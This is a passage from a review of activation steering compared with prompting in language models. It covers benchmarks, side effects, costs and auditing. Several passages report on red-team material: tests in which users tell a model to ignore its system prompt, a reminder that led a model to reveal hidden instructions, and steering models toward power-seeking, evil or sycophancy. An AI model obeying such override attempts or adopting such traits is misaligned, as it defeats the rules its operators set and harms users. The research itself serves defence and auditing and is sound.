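| Difference between averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting and fine-tuning performed similarly in the smaller model, but prompting did much better in the larger one. Probes ranked near the bottom, although they were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. The most readable attention heads in *COMPASS* showed a similar pattern.

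The test suits prompting because the target is easy to put into words and the models were trained to follow instructions. The judge is also imprecise. In a check with five people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as closely as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

### Where the ranking stands now

Sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on topics from several of the sites, but worse than a prompt.

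Better training helped more. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector so that adding it makes a reply with the concept more likely and removing its direction makes the ordinary reply more likely. A single vector trained this way scored 0.892 on the 9B model's layer-20 concepts. On a smaller set of concepts in Gemma-3-27B, it scored 1.269, compared with 1.547 for prompting.

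Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering to imitate a prompt. They ran the same reply through a model with and without the steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others' hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, PSR, therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation $s$:

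$$s \;\rightarrow\; s + \alpha\,\max(0,\; s \cdot w + b)\, v$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The best version does this in every layer. On the layer-20 concepts, it scored 0.871 with the 2B model and 1.120 with the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075.

Steering has therefore overtaken prompting on AxBench's measure. But this version of PSR changes the whole residual stream at every layer, which is far from a small local change, and it needs a working prompt to imitate. It also did worse than prompting on formatting instructions, such as a request for three sections. Gemma-2-9B followed these instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. One reason is that a single learned direction cannot specify the number of sections.

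The ranking changes again when more side effects are measured. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma-2 models. It measured damage as the average of eleven kinds, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics, social bias and weaker resistance to jailbreaks. If an activation-steering method made a model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did, it also did more damage.

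In their tests of the 9B model on 50 concepts in English, PSR raised the concept rating by 1.41 points and the prompt raised it by 1.08. But PSR lowered relevance by 0.20 and fluency by 0.10, while the prompt lowered each by 0.04. PSR still scores higher than the prompt on AxBench's harmonic mean, so the choice depends on how much relevance and fluency a developer will give up for a stronger effect.

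To check that the result didn't depend on weighting all eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, no other method both had a stronger effect and did less damage than the prompt. When the weightings favoured only a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. All of these comparisons use fairly small Gemma models, so the ranking could differ in the largest current models.

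The same study tested whether methods built with English examples worked on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, the prompt kept all of its benefit, PSR kept 92%, and the difference-between-averages method kept 46%. In the 9B model, PSR and the prompt both kept about 95%. The concept usually carried over better than the quality of the answer.

Only one of the 23 methods, AUSteer, acts on individual units. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. In Yang and colleagues' test, it changed the overall score by about −0.01 in both models, no better than a vector built from shuffled labels. Yang and colleagues selected only the top ten units, which may have been too few for open-ended writing. Ernst and colleagues needed about 1,000 attention-head coordinates to match the best dense methods on AxBench, though the comparison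 is rough because the two methods use different units. The result is evidence against AUSteer in this setup, but it doesn't show that other interventions on a few components would fail.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

AxBench's concepts are mostly topics and kinds of wording. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in five categories, from using double spaces to imitating Albert Einstein. For each behaviour, they subtracted Llama-3.1-8B's average activation on opposite or neutral prompts from its average on prompts that asked for the behaviour. They added the difference at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies from 0 to 100. For the prompting baseline, they only told the model who or what it was.

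| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, formatting, varied widely. Steering produced double spacing well, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

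Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The poor result for public figures supports this, but how the other types of behaviour rank is less certain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour had lower peaks and declined at lower strengths. They also steered only one layer, and another might work better for roles that require more knowledge.

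The table also doesn't account for the quality of the replies. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. This may explain why misaligned behaviour looks so easy to produce here, even though Izawa and colleagues could hardly ever make a model both evil and coherent by steering three heads.

Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. To make the comparison with prompting fairer, they measured the traits at the coherence level that prompting produced. In Qwen2.5-7B, all-layer PSR scored 83.9 and prompting scored 71.6, but in each of two Llama models PSR was only about one point ahead.

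A developer can't easily tell in advance which behaviours will respond to targeted intervention. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how clearly the examples for a vector differed and how well the vector worked.

### What each method costs

A developer who wants to steer a few components has to do the following:

1. **Find the components.** Depending on the method, this takes anything from a set of recorded activations to over a thousand benchmark runs, and the search has to start again for each model.
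2. **Build the vector.** AxBench used 144 short examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. Tuning costs more. Wu, Yu and colleagues made 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones, though the resulting settings serve many concepts.
3. **Set the strength.** AxBench's 14 strengths and ten requests mean 140 replies per concept, each with three ratings. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that a small change in strength can make the text collapse.
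4. **Change the serving software.** The program that runs the model has to alter activations as it generates each token. This also slows generation.
5. **Repeat the work after an update.** New weights can change the components, the direction or the right strength.

Estimates of how much steering slows a model vary. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) added steering to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With many requests at once, steering one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model reduced the number of tokens per second by 10% for short replies and 4% for long ones. Applying three vectors at every layer reduced it by 19% and 9%. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* reports about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering, compared with 10 without it. A developer can avoid the slowdown by storing a constant offset or scaling factor in the weights, but it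 then applies to every request.

A prompt needs none of these steps. The AxBench prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens, and a language model wrote them from a template. The model being steered has to process those tokens with each request, unless the server stores the result for reuse. A prompt works through an ordinary API, and a developer can test the same text on a new model.

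A small adapter falls between the two. Training one takes examples and computation, much like training a vector, but doesn't require a search for components. A LoRA adapter adds no computation per token once the developer merges it into the weights, but merging is impractical when one server has to switch between many adapters. A steering vector is easier to turn up, turn down or remove.

After a modest update to a model, a developer may be able to reuse the same list of components and recheck only the strength of the intervention, though a newly trained model would need a new search. The retrieval heads described earlier stayed largely the same when developers fine-tuned a base model, and hallucination neurons found in chat models also predicted hallucinations in the base models.

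### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt is text, so other text can override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep a concept out of a model's replies. They either prompted the model to avoid it or subtracted a multiple of the concept's trained vector from one layer's activations. The prompt worked better when users' requests merely invited the concept, but the vector worked much better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. The table shows the scores, with the concept rating reversed so that higher means better suppression.

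| Test | Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request invites the concept | Prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Request invites the concept | Vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| User tries to override the system prompt | Prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User tries to override the system prompt | Prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| User tries to override the system prompt | Vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

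(The override tests used 20 stricter rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the first two rows.)

The prompt was less effective in the larger model, probably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's better. When another attack filled the user's message with examples of the rule being broken, a reminder placed after the message worked about as well as the vector, though it could lead the model to reveal its hidden instructions. These results are a good reason to consider steering when users may be hostile, but they apply to a direction in the whole residual stream. The protection also disappears if the attacker has the weights and can leave the vector out.

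Ablation can also do more than a prompt. A system prompt can include an instruction not to write code, but zeroing the five heads that Bair and colleagues found in Qwen-2.5-14B lowered the model's coding score to zero. Steering can also vary the strength of an effect smoothly, while words like "slightly" or "very" in a prompt give much less precise control.

Targeted intervention and prompting can also work together. Adding single-layer PSR to a written formatting instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's success rate from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. In Phi-3-mini, the rate rose from 72.5% to 89.8% and coherence fell by about two points.

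### A product feature or an auditing tool

An intervention has to meet fewer requirements in an audit than in a product. An auditor already has the weights, can try many intervention strengths on a few prompts, and can tolerate some broken text if the rest reveals a hidden behaviour. In Anthropic's November 2026 research, described earlier, neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. The researchers steered the models by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, so the steering acted on directions across a whole layer. In the unlearning study, researchers did act on the neurons themselves, resetting a few dozen to bring back answers.

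Anthropic's best-known public example of targeted intervention is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic amplified a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is a direction across a whole layer rather than a few heads or neurons.

Xu and colleagues write that their software, *EasySteer*, turns steering into a "production-ready capability". It is 11 to 22 times as fast as two earlier tools. They also report higher accuracy on TruthfulQA and, in another test, 40% fewer tokens spent on reasoning. Kadem and Zheng similarly hold that developers can already control behaviour through selected attention heads.

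The speed measurements meet much of the objection that steering slows a model down, but they were made with vectors of zeros, which leave the model's text unchanged. Real vectors can make a model respond badly. In one *EasySteer* demonstration, a model steered towards happiness was asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, and it called losing a pet "a very special and joyful occasion". The software lets developers limit steering to certain tokens or conditions, but they still have to work out when to apply the vector.

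Jørgensen and Hansen take the opposite view, calling steering with features "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They value it for research, because producing a concept by steering is better evidence of what a feature does than a correlation in one dataset. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) takes a position between these two. It treats steering as a form of adaptation alongside prompting and fine-tuning, with the advantage that its changes are local and reversible.

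For ordinary requests that a developer can put into words, the evidence favours Jørgensen and Hansen, since prompts do less damage and are easier to maintain. Steering in products has a stronger case when users try to override a prompt, or when steering improves on a prompt that already works.
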